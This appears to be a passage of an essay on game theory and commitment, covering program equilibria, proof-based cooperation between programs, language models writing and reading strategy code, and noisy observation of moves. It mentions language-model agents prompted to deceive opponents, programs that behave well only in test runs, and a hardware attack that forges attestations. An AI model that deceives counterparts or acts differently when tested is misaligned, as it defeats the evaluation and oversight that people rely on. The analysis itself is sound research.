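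Being trustworthy may still be an advantage outside the laboratory, where people usually choose whom to deal with and already know something about them. Laboratory players meet once, can't refuse to play, and have ten to thirty minutes to form an impression. In Brosig's experiment, players who had met before predicted each other perfectly, but there were too few of them to prove much. In the first of Sparks's experiments, acquaintances did no better than chance.

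The required accuracy also depends heavily on the game. Suppose the ride out of the desert is worth $1,000 to the hitchhiker, and keeping his promise to pay costs him $100. The driver takes him with probability *p* if he is honest and *q* if he isn't. His expected gain is $900*p* if he is honest and $1,000*q* if he isn't, so honesty pays if *p*/*q* is above 1.11. If his life is at stake, almost any ratio above 1 is enough. Unlike a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, he gives up nothing until he has been helped, so nobody can exploit him. If the driver had even the modest accuracy that strangers achieve in the laboratory, honesty would be the better disposition for the hitchhiker.

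A vengeful temper is much harder to justify in this way, at least for a blackmailer. A vengeful baron loses 100 whenever the countess refuses, while a bluffer loses nothing, and both get 10 when she pays. If she would pay a bluffer half the time, the vengeful baron does better only when she pays him more than 95 percent of the time. With the pooled accuracy from the experiments, she would pay him about 69 percent of the time. He would then lose about 24 on average, while the bluffer would gain 5, a difference of about 29.

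## Programs that read each other's source code

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then picks an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player can gain by switching programs while the other player's program stays the same.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites papers by R. P. McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) as early accounts of games between programs that read each other's source code. The name "program equilibrium" comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Tennenholtz starts from John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare with other files.

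### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the unchanged program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

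Unlike the robbers in their cells, programs that read each other's source code can check on each other before choosing. Their threat to defect, like the baron's blackmail policy, works without anyone having to carry it out.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because nothing does better against such a program than defecting. Exchanging source code makes cooperation possible in a single game between selfish players but doesn't guarantee it.

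The identical-copy program is also fragile. Suppose two programmers write it, and one of them types an extra space. The space doesn't change how the program works, but each program now finds a difference and defects, and both players get 1. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand. People who can talk could do that easily, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement, but two strangers who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write the program differently.

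### The folk theorems

Tennenholtz extends the method to any game with finitely many players and actions. All the players submit the same text, which lists an agreed action for each of them and a punishment for anyone who submits something else. The harshest punishment holds a player to the lowest payoff the others can force on someone who responds as well as possible, which Tennenholtz calls the threat point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least that much.

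Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it. In Tennenholtz's version, players can get a set of payoffs in some program equilibrium exactly when independent choices, possibly random ones, can produce those payoffs and each player gets at least the threat point.

Some of these equilibria are unattractive. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 40 percent of the time, they average 1.2 and 4.2. Both averages exceed 1, so some pair of programs supports this lopsided deal. The theorem also applies to blackmail. If the baron and the countess submitted programs, he could hold her to −100, and she could hold him to 0. Both do better than that if she pays, so she pays in one program equilibrium. In another, she refuses and he keeps quiet. The theorem gives no reason to expect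 one rather than the other.

Players who choose independently can't achieve some good deals. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which two players each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If they tossed a coin to decide who gives way, each would get 5 on average. When they choose independently, the most they can both get is 3.125 on average, by each fighting five-eighths of the time.

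Kalai and colleagues solve this with a lottery that the players control jointly, so neither can bias the result. Two players can then achieve any average payoffs that a lottery over the outcomes could give, provided each gets at least the threat point. Committing is also voluntary in their model. A player can decline and play the original game, and the other player's commitment can't depend on which action he then picks.

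Conditional commitments can contradict each other. Suppose two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each would have to be $50 below the other. Conditional commitments can also leave the outcome undetermined. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to match what the other does, they could keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting.

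Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer and is aggressive otherwise. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they get the cooperative settlement, and neither lawyer has to wait for the other to act first.

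### Running the other program

A program that responded to the other program's action would not be affected by stray spaces in the other's code. It could run the other program and copy its action. But two such programs would never finish, because each would keep running the other.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

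When two copies meet, one may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chance that it continues past *n* runs is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. It takes (1 − ε)/ε test runs on average, which is 2 if ε is one-third and 99 if ε is one in a hundred. The last copy in the chain cooperates outright, the one that ran it imitates it, and so on back to the start, so both players' programs always cooperate.

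To see whether a player could do better with another program, suppose a rival program defects against Oesterheld's with probability *q*.

1. Oesterheld's program defects only if it does a test run (probability 1 − ε) and the rival defects in that run (probability *q*). It therefore defects with probability *d* = (1 − ε)*q*.
2. The rival gets 3 when both cooperate, 5 when only it defects, 1 when both defect and 0 when only it cooperates. Its average payoff is 3(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) + 5*q*(1 − *d*) + *qd*.
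3. Putting in the value of *d* and simplifying gives 3 − (1 − 3ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so the rival never gets more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If ε is larger, the rival can gain by defecting occasionally. With ε at 0.4, a rival that defects one time in six averages about 3.02, while one that always defects averages 2.6.

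The calculation assumes that the rival behaves the same way in a test run as in the real game. This is reasonable in a program game, because the rival receives the same input both times and has no other information. A program that could tell the two apart would cooperate in test runs and defect in the real game.

Oesterheld's program loses a little from its blind cooperation. Against a program that always defects, it averages 1 − ε, while the defector averages 1 + 4ε. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of test runs.

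### What simulation can support

The same method works for one-sided promises. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which one player can keep $3 or send it to a second player, who then receives $6 and can keep it all or return $4. A selfish receiver would keep everything, so the sender has no reason to send the money. The receiver can solve this by submitting a program that always returns $4, provided the sender's program runs that program twice and sends the $3 only if it returns $4 both times.

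One run would not be enough. A receiver whose program kept everything one time in four would pass a single test three times out of four and average $2.25, which is more than the $2 an honest receiver gets. With two tests, the cheat averages about $1.69. (The driver in the desert would no doubt have liked to run the hitchhiker twice.)

With more than two programs, the simulations may never end. If each of three programs runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts almost two more on average. When ε is 0.1, the process has at most a one-in-nine chance of ever ending. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having every program use a shared list of random numbers to decide when to stop. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it runs, which makes them stop sooner.

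With a shared list of random numbers, programs that run one another can support any average payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as everyone gets strictly more than the threat point. Without the list, they can't support every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. To punish the first pirate for taking 14, both of the others have to hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. If she defects three-quarters of the time, each of the others can catch her at most that often, and they don't always catch her at the same time. She averages 10.75, which is more than she would get by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs can't prevent this if they learn about one another only by simulation, have no shared random numbers, and can't punish her by failing to finish. Tennenholtz's exact copies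 can prevent it because they detect a changed text every time.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program can also reason about the other program's code without running it. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a program that searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Earlier researchers had called a version with unlimited time FairBot.

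Löb's theorem, which led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill, here leads two such programs to cooperate. Most people don't expect this when they first consider the problem. To prove that the second program cooperates, the first seems to need a proof that the second will find a proof that the first cooperates, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science students and academics, around 95 percent guessed that the search for a proof would fail, in which case both programs would defect. Call the programs A and B, and let S be the statement "A and B both cooperate".

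1. Suppose S is provable. Then there is a proof that B cooperates and a proof that A cooperates.
2. A, searching for long enough, finds the proof about B, so A cooperates.
3. B finds the proof about A in the same way, so B cooperates.
4. S is therefore true if it is provable. This follows from the two programs' code, so their formal system can prove it too.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
6. Each program finds its proof, and both cooperate.

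The argument still works if A and B have different source code. They could even be written in different programming languages, provided that the formal system can describe both.

S also covers each program's own action, so A could infer from the proof that it will itself cooperate. This doesn't stop A from cooperating, because A doesn't follow Nesov's rule of doing whatever it proves it won't do. An agent with that rule would have to defect once it proved that it would cooperate.

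The program is also impossible to exploit. It cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program cooperates, and a sound formal system proves only true statements. It therefore never cooperates with a program that defects, whereas Oesterheld's program sometimes does. However, it may defect against a program that would have cooperated, if that program's code is too complex for anyone to prove much about it. Critch and colleagues describe this as rewarding cooperation only when it is "legible".

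Real programs have to stop searching eventually, so suppose each considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. Steps 2 and 3 then fail if the shortest proof of S is too long, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem no longer applies. In 2019 Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length. It concerns a statement about programs with limit *k*, and a second limit that grows faster than the logarithm of *k*. If the system can prove, for all large *k*, that the statement is true whenever it has a proof within the second limit, then it can prove the statement for all *k* above some threshold. Two copies of the program therefore cooperate once *k* is large enough. With a limit of ten characters, they could prove nothing useful and both would defect.

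Searching for a proof can also be slow, because a program that tries every string of characters in alphabetical order needs exponentially more time as the proof gets longer. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the search order, so programmers could have both programs try a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. In 2022 they listed running two such programs on an ordinary computer as an open problem. Cooper and colleagues add that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about it, but it is still possible to run it.

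### Programs that turn out differently than they look

It is understandable that 95 percent guessed wrong, because several programs of this kind behave in ways that are hard to foresee. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. It is more lenient in one respect, since it defects only against programs that really do defect and so never exploits anyone. Yet two copies of it defect against each other. Let S now be "both programs defect". A proof of S would make both programs defect, so S is provable by the same six steps, and both defect.

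Similar results hold for programs that look for proofs about conditional statements. All of these results hold when the limit on proof length is large enough.

| Program's rule | Two copies |
|---|---|
| Defect, unless there is a proof that the other cooperates | Both cooperate |
| Cooperate, unless there is a proof that the other defects | Both defect |
| Defect, unless there is a proof that if I cooperate, the other does too | Both cooperate |
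| Cooperate, unless there is a proof that if I cooperate, the other defects | Both defect |

The suspicious programs in the first and third rows also cooperate with each other, and the trusting ones in the second and fourth rows defect against each other. As of 2022, nobody had shown what happens when the program in the first row meets the one in the second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the suspicious program defects and the trusting one cooperates, but the obvious symmetry argument doesn't quite work.

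The results also hold for programs that are not certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with at least some probability, such as 95 percent, and if it finds one, cooperates with that same probability. At 95 percent, two copies playing each other both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time.

Critch and colleagues think this may matter for companies and governments that let outsiders inspect their rules. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure that it would defect. If they then let each other inspect their rules, each may correctly conclude that the other is about to defect, because the other has concluded the same about it. They advise organisations to adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will, and to adopt it before becoming transparent.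 The advice is sensible, but an organisation's staff don't search for proofs, and we can only guess whether they would reason their way to the same result.

### Language models as authors and readers

For a long time, few people managed to write programs that could analyse an unfamiliar opponent. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random. Language models can read code that nobody designed for easy analysis, and several researchers have recently tested them on this task.

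Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 percent of the time when the code had no comments or revealing class names, and 84.2 percent when every name was gibberish. Strategies that used random numbers were harder to predict. This accuracy is high, but the question had only two possible answers and the opponent was the simplest possible. Predicting what programs will do when each reads the other's code is much harder.

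Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A coin is worth 1 point to whoever takes it, but a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of his colour. In each of ten rounds of programming, the model saw its opponent's program from the previous round and wrote a new one of its own. The researchers told some copies of the model simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

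Every type generally scored best when paired with the cooperative type. The deceptive type tried to exploit its opponents more often than the others, but didn't score much better. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which types would spread if players copied successful types, pure score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative types could last, and so could a population of deceptive ones.

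These experiments are only weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation. Each program played its opponent ten times in a row, and in a repeated game a player can reward and punish without seeing any code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round of programming, and later relied on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on variants of tit for tat. Much of the remaining code-reading happened between rounds, when the model itself read the old program and wrote a reply.

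In Lin, Zhu and colleagues' *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), two players took turns having o4-mini write a program in response to the other player's code, then test and improve it. The finished programs don't read anything. In three games where both players get the same payoff and only need to coordinate, the players reached the best outcome almost at once. In a task where two agents have to gather food together on a grid, the results fluctuated and got worse in the later stages. Neither player in these games had anything to gain from cheating, so the games test coordination rather than commitment.

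Glass is closer to a program game, but its strategies are written in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally or takes all of it, knowing the text of the other player's strategy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies played the dictator against all nine, including itself. Each additional unit of money adds less to a player's payoff, so when the sum is 60, an equal split raises the recipient's payoff by about five times as much as it lowers the dictator's.

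"Mirror" won. It shares with exactly those strategies that would share with it, and eight of the nine strategies did. The strategy that always takes came last, and only the strategy that shares with everybody shared with it. The strategy that shares with everybody came second to last, partly because some strategies punish any strategy that shares with takers.

When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent, as they are for two players who promise to match each other. The model judged that Mirror shares, but no theorem proves this, and a different reader could have decided otherwise. The ranking also depends on which nine strategies Glass included, most of which were favorable to conditional cooperators. Still, the conditional strategies did well without the readers needing identical texts or formal proofs.

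### What a program game takes for granted

Critch and colleagues argue that transparency is a less unusual assumption than it seems. For players to settle on a Nash equilibrium in a single game, each has to know what the other will do, and players who understand each other that well could often show each other binding plans instead. The argument has some force, but a program game requires players to know more. A robber can expect the other robber to confess by knowing only what is good for him, but to rely on the other's program, he has to know how it responds to the program he is submitting, which is hard to tell from anything but the program itself.

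The code a player shows must also be the code they submit. A player who displayed the identical-copy program but secretly submitted one that always defects would get 5, and the other player would get nothing. In Tennenholtz's model this can't happen, because a shared computer receives both programs and gives each program the other's true text. Similarly, in Kalai and colleagues' model, a newspaper or a legal authority checks that the shops' advertisements lead to definite prices.

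The other program also has to take in all of the code that matters. A single line that switches to defection under some rare condition could undo the commitment in the rest of the program. Exact comparison would catch such a line, and so would a proof, since a proof has to cover whatever the program does in the game. A test run would catch it only if the condition arose during the run, and a language model might skim past it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their experiments assume perfect transparency, which may overstate what agents would see of each other in other settings.

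Finally, the code that others read must also carry out the action. In Glass's tournament, the model that interprets a strategy also executes it, so no dictator can publish a generous text and then take the money. Tennenholtz's shared computer runs the programs to determine their actions, but he notes that it need not have the authority to carry those actions out. If the players do that themselves, they can ignore the result. When Armstrong describes the baron as a program, nobody else can keep quiet after the program returns "reveal". A human baron who had only written the program would still have to reveal the affair himself, and he could choose not to.

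## What the counterpart can observe

If the countess has never heard of the baron's messenger, she will refuse to pay, the letter will become public, and each of them will lose 100. Schelling treated two requirements separately in 1960. The agent must be unable to take the commitment back, and the other side must learn of it reliably.

Economists' models of commitment usually assume that the counterpart sees the first move perfectly. Bagwell (1992), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, concluded that the advantage of moving first disappears entirely if the counterpart's view of that move is even slightly imperfect.

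### A first move seen through noise

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example. One can read the example as a market with two firms, in which the leader sets its output before the follower. Each pair of payoffs lists the leader's first.

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces normally |
|---|---|---|
| Leader floods the market | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
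| Leader produces normally | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with normal output than by flooding the market, whether the follower produces little (6 against 5) or normally (4 against 3). Both firms then produce normally and get 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its choice, the follower produces little after a flood and normally after normal output. The leader therefore gets 5 from flooding the market and 4 from normal output, so it floods the market.

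Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is right 99 times in 100. If she is sure that the leader has flooded the market, she will treat a report of normal output as an error and produce little anyway. But a leader who expects her to produce little whatever she hears does better with normal output, which earns it 6, so she would be wrong to be sure of a flood. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises is the one where both produce normally, as if the leader had moved in secret. The same argument works if only one report in a million is wrong.

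The argument requires a leader who would rather not have committed once the follower has responded. This is true of the hitchhiker, who is better off keeping his $100 if the driver is sure he will pay and attributes any shifty look to nerves. The baron, however, loses nothing by making his threat when the countess pays. If she is sure of the threat and would ignore any rumour that he had lost his resolve, he gets 10 with or without the letter, so he has no reason to take it back. Even a small fee for the messenger would give him a reason, since he could save the money by not hiring one.

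### The reply from mixed equilibria

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. Suppose the leader floods the market 99 times in 100. A report of normal output is then as likely to be a false report of a flood (0.99 × 0.01) as a true report of normal output (0.01 × 0.99). The follower averages 2.5 from either reply, so she is willing to produce normally after about 51 percent of such reports, which makes the leader indifferent between its two moves. The leader averages 4.99, close to the 5 it would get if she always saw its move correctly.

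Turocy computes three equilibria for reports that are 99 percent accurate. In one, the leader never floods the market, in another it seldom does, and in the third it nearly always does. The third kind exists only when accuracy is at least 75 percent, and even at 75 percent the leader's average payoff is 4.5.

Van Damme and Hurkens prove that an equilibrium of the third kind always exists in Bagwell's game when the noise is small, and they offer a theory of how players choose among equilibria that selects this one. Other theories select different equilibria. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reports that Oechssler and Schlag found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they studied led to the outcome without commitment. One may also wonder why a leader who is indifferent between two moves would mix them in the exact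 proportion the equilibrium requires.

Giovanni Maggi found an alternative to the randomising. If the leader knows something about itself that the follower doesn't, such as its production costs, different types of leader will choose differently, so the follower can't be sure of the move before the report arrives. She then has a reason to act on the report, which restores most of the advantage of committing.

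### Paying to look

The follower may instead be able to see the leader's move perfectly, but only by paying to look. Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that any price, however small, destroys the leader's advantage in equilibria where neither player randomises. The follower is already sure what the leader did, so it won't pay to check, and the leader then has no reason to keep its commitment.

Here too, a mixed equilibrium can preserve the commitment. Suppose that looking costs the follower 0.01 in the market game. If the leader produces normally one time in a hundred, the follower's expected gain from looking equals its cost, so she is willing to look half the time and to produce little when she doesn't look. The leader gets 5 from flooding the market. It gets 4 from normal output if she looks and 6 if she doesn't, which also averages 5. The leader therefore keeps the full advantage of commitment,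 but only because it produces normally just often enough to make looking worthwhile.

Várdy and John Morgan later showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that this escape is unavailable in many standard games. If firms can choose any output, instead of one of two, the leader typically has a single best output given what it expects, so it has no reason to randomise. A small cost of observing the leader's move then leaves both sides with the payoffs they would have had if the move were invisible. The result assumes full rationality, and the leader's advantage returns in models where players sometimes make mistakes.

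The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can observe. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) compares a follower who can pay to see her rival's effort with one who can pay to see how effective that effort was. Any cost of observation destroys the advantage of commitment in the first case, but the advantage survives a small cost in the second. The difference makes sense because a follower may be certain how hard her rival worked and still not know how effective the work was.

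Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer find the same principle behind all of these results. When the follower is free to ignore or refuse the information, commitment can help the leader only if the information is useful to her, which it isn't if she is already certain what the leader has done. They think people are rarely that certain about someone else's actions without looking, except in game theory. This seems right about the countess, who would surely still like to see the letter even though she can work out that a rational baron would have hired the messenger.

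The difficulty also shrinks if the follower sees the move without having to choose to look. In another of Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's market games, the leader gets 6 without commitment and 7 with it. The follower sees the leader's move perfectly with probability *p* and otherwise sees nothing. The leader gets 7 if *p* is at least three-quarters and gains nothing from commitment if *p* is below two-thirds. A commitment is therefore worth more when the counterpart can hardly miss it than when she has to look for it.

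### What people do with noisy reports

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had economics students play a game with the same structure for money. Each leader wrote a move on a sticker and hid it in an envelope, then drew a numbered chip to decide whether the report on the outside would be true. The follower chose before opening the envelope. Players met a new partner every round.

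| | No noise | 1% noise | 10% noise | 10% noise, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of leaders | 20 | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| Committed in the first round | 15 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Committed in the last round | 14 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| Games with the commitment outcome | 69% | 74% | 47% | 61% |
| Games with the outcome of simultaneous play | 22% | 13% | 40% | 24% |

With 10 percent noise, most leaders began by declining to commit, as Bagwell's analysis would suggest, but started committing as they learned how followers behaved. Across the three noisy sessions, followers who received a report of commitment ignored it in only 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5 percent, compared with 10.4 percent without noise. Followers seem to have treated a report much as they would have treated the move itself. Two leaders in the ten-round session almost never committed, and explained afterwards that they wanted to avoid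 the lowest payoff.

The session with 1 percent noise ended closer to full commitment than the session with none. Huck and Müller suspect that students in the simpler game got bored and started varying their moves, so the difference doesn't show that a little noise helps. Too few followers received a report of normal output to show that players had reached van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, and the students may just have believed what they read on the envelope.

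Morgan and Várdy ran a similar experiment in which followers had to pay to see the leader's move. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders kept their advantage when the price was low and lost it when the price was high. The size of the price therefore matters when people play, although in the equilibria without randomising even the smallest price removes the leader's advantage.

### Whether the displayed program is the one that runs

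The baron could show the countess a program instead of a letter. But without something like Tennenholtz's shared computer, the printout is only weak evidence of which program will act, since a bluffing baron would hand over the same printout as an honest one.

Some processors can provide signed evidence of which program they loaded, which engineers call remote attestation. When a program loads, the chip computes a fingerprint, a short string that would almost certainly be different if even one character of the program had been changed. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the code the countess has read, she has good evidence that a genuine chip of that make loaded that code. She still doesn't know whether the baron has a second machine with different instructions.

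She also has to trust a chip that sits in the baron's house. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere described a device, built for under $1,000, that intercepts data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. Someone with an attestation key can forge evidence that a machine is running software it isn't. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the baron has.

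A cryptographic proof of computation lets the counterpart verify a program's output without trusting a chip. Whoever runs the program also produces a short proof that this program, given this input, returns this output. Anyone can check the proof without running the program again. In some versions they don't have to see the program, as long as its owner has published a cryptographic fingerprint that commits the owner to that program. The main practical drawback is that producing the proof takes far more computation than running the program.

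The baron could use such a proof to show that his program returns "reveal" on the input "the countess refuses". The countess would learn more from this than from a fingerprint, because she wouldn't have to work out the output herself, but she still wouldn't know whether he will act on that output. To make the output binding, the program must control something that matters, such as the account that holds the baron's bond.

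### Genuine code that readers can't work out

A counterpart who knows that she has the right program may still be unable to predict what it will do. In 2022, Critch and his colleagues left open what happens when two particular programs, each only a few lines long, play each other. One defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and the other cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for a proof system that treats the two actions alike.

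Their argument starts from the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the suspicious program produces the trusting program. The same swap turns any proof that the trusting program cooperates into an equally long proof that the suspicious program defects. So either both programs find the proofs they seek, or neither does. If both did, the trusting program would defect even though the suspicious program had proved that the trusting program cooperates. A sound system can't prove anything false, so neither finds a proof. The suspicious program therefore defects and the trusting one cooperates, as Critch and his colleagues had guessed.

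The outcomes of some other pairings are still unsettled. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is, word for word, the trusting program. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. A human reader can see at once that it cooperates with the suspicious program, because no such proof exists. But the suspicious program will cooperate in return only if it can prove this within its own limit on proof length, which requires proving that the other program's search finds nothing.

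Proving that a search has failed can require a proof longer than the search allows. For example, a program might look for a proof, up to some length, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be false. So it finds none, and it defects.
2. Suppose there were a proof, within the same length, that the search fails and the program therefore defects.
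3. That would be exactly the proof the program was looking for, so the search would have succeeded.
4. There is therefore no such proof within that length, although the program does defect.

How much longer the proof has to be is an open problem in logic. The answer determines whether the suspicious program cooperates with its well-meaning opponent or exploits it.

### Seeing only part of a program

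Duclaux and colleagues also study players who have only partial information about each other's programs. Instead of its opponent's code, each program receives a belief that assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The opponent's actual program determines this belief. The players are fully transparent if the belief always gives probability 1 to the actual program, and they see nothing of each other's programs if the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

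A program that is uncertain which opponent it faces can use a threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. It adds up the probabilities of all the programs it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total reaches the threshold. Suppose it assigns a 70 percent probability to a reliable partner and 30 percent to a program that always defects. It cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8. Even the suspicious program can be exploited in this setting, because it may face an opponent to which it assigned a low probability.

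Duclaux and colleagues say a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises, program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both defect.

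The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but one player would do better with a different action, given what the other program does. That player can swap in a lookalike that takes the better action. The other program receives the same belief as before, so it acts as before, and the player gains by switching. The two programs were therefore not in equilibrium.

A counterpart might know a program's language, its author and nine-tenths of its code, but none of this would help if the remaining tenth decides the action. Testing the program has a similar weakness. If the counterpart sees how it behaves on a thousand test inputs, the owner can substitute another program that behaves the same on those inputs and differently on every other input. Tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from the real occasion. Oesterheld's simulating program depends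 on the same condition.

Cooperation may be possible even when the opponent has incomplete information about a player's program. The theorem applies only if each program a player might submit looks the same to the opponent as at least one program for each other action. With eight programs and two actions, this condition fails if the opponent can sort the programs into five or more groups.

This is compatible with Bagwell's result, in which even an excellent signal was worthless, because the models differ. Bagwell's reports are noisy, so a follower can attribute any unexpected report to error. In this model a given program always produces the same belief, so an unexpected belief can only mean that the opponent has switched programs. The programs also respond to beliefs as their code dictates, whereas Bagwell's follower chooses whether to respond after seeing the report.

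### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues studied the cases between the extremes using eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including the suspicious and trusting ones, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. A program scored 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. They computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common.

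Under full transparency, they found three groups of equilibria. Both players always cooperate and get 2 each in the first, and always defect and get nothing in the second. In the third, both players randomise among three programs, cooperate with each other 11 times in 18 and average 1.5. The suspicious program was the only one that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least one-ninth. Every simulated population ended up fully cooperative.

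They then varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. Programs could resemble each other in how they acted against the same opponents or in the text of their code.

| Caution | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, likeness in behaviour | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, likeness in code |
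|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and likeness in behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the threshold, populations nearly always end in mutual defection, but in a few narrow ranges they cycle without settling.

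The exact thresholds deserve little weight because they come from eight chosen programs and one set of payoffs. They also depend on the outcomes assumed for pairings that logic hasn't settled. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the difficult proofs don't fit within the limit. If they do, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold, and 95.9 percent of populations reach full cooperation under full transparency instead of all of them. The low thresholds for moderately cautious programs are more interesting because they suggest that a counterpart may not need to see most of a program for cooperation to last.

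### Revealing information on conditions

An agent may also decide how much to reveal. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. The defender is equally likely to be strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 20 percent chance. Fighting is worth 60 to a strong defender and nothing to a weak one. The challenger can't tell which it faces. Offering 60 would guarantee peace and leave the challenger with 40. Offering almost nothing would leave it with about 50 on average, because a weak defender would accept, leaving it nearly 100, and a strong one would fight, leaving it 0. The challenger therefore makes the low offer, and half the time the result is a war that both could have avoided.

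A strong defender could prevent the war by proving its strength, but suppose it can do so only by revealing its battle plans, and a challenger who had seen them would win half the time. Once the plans were revealed, fighting would be worth 30 to the defender, so the challenger would offer it 30. A strong defender would rather keep its plans secret and fight, which is worth 60 to it.

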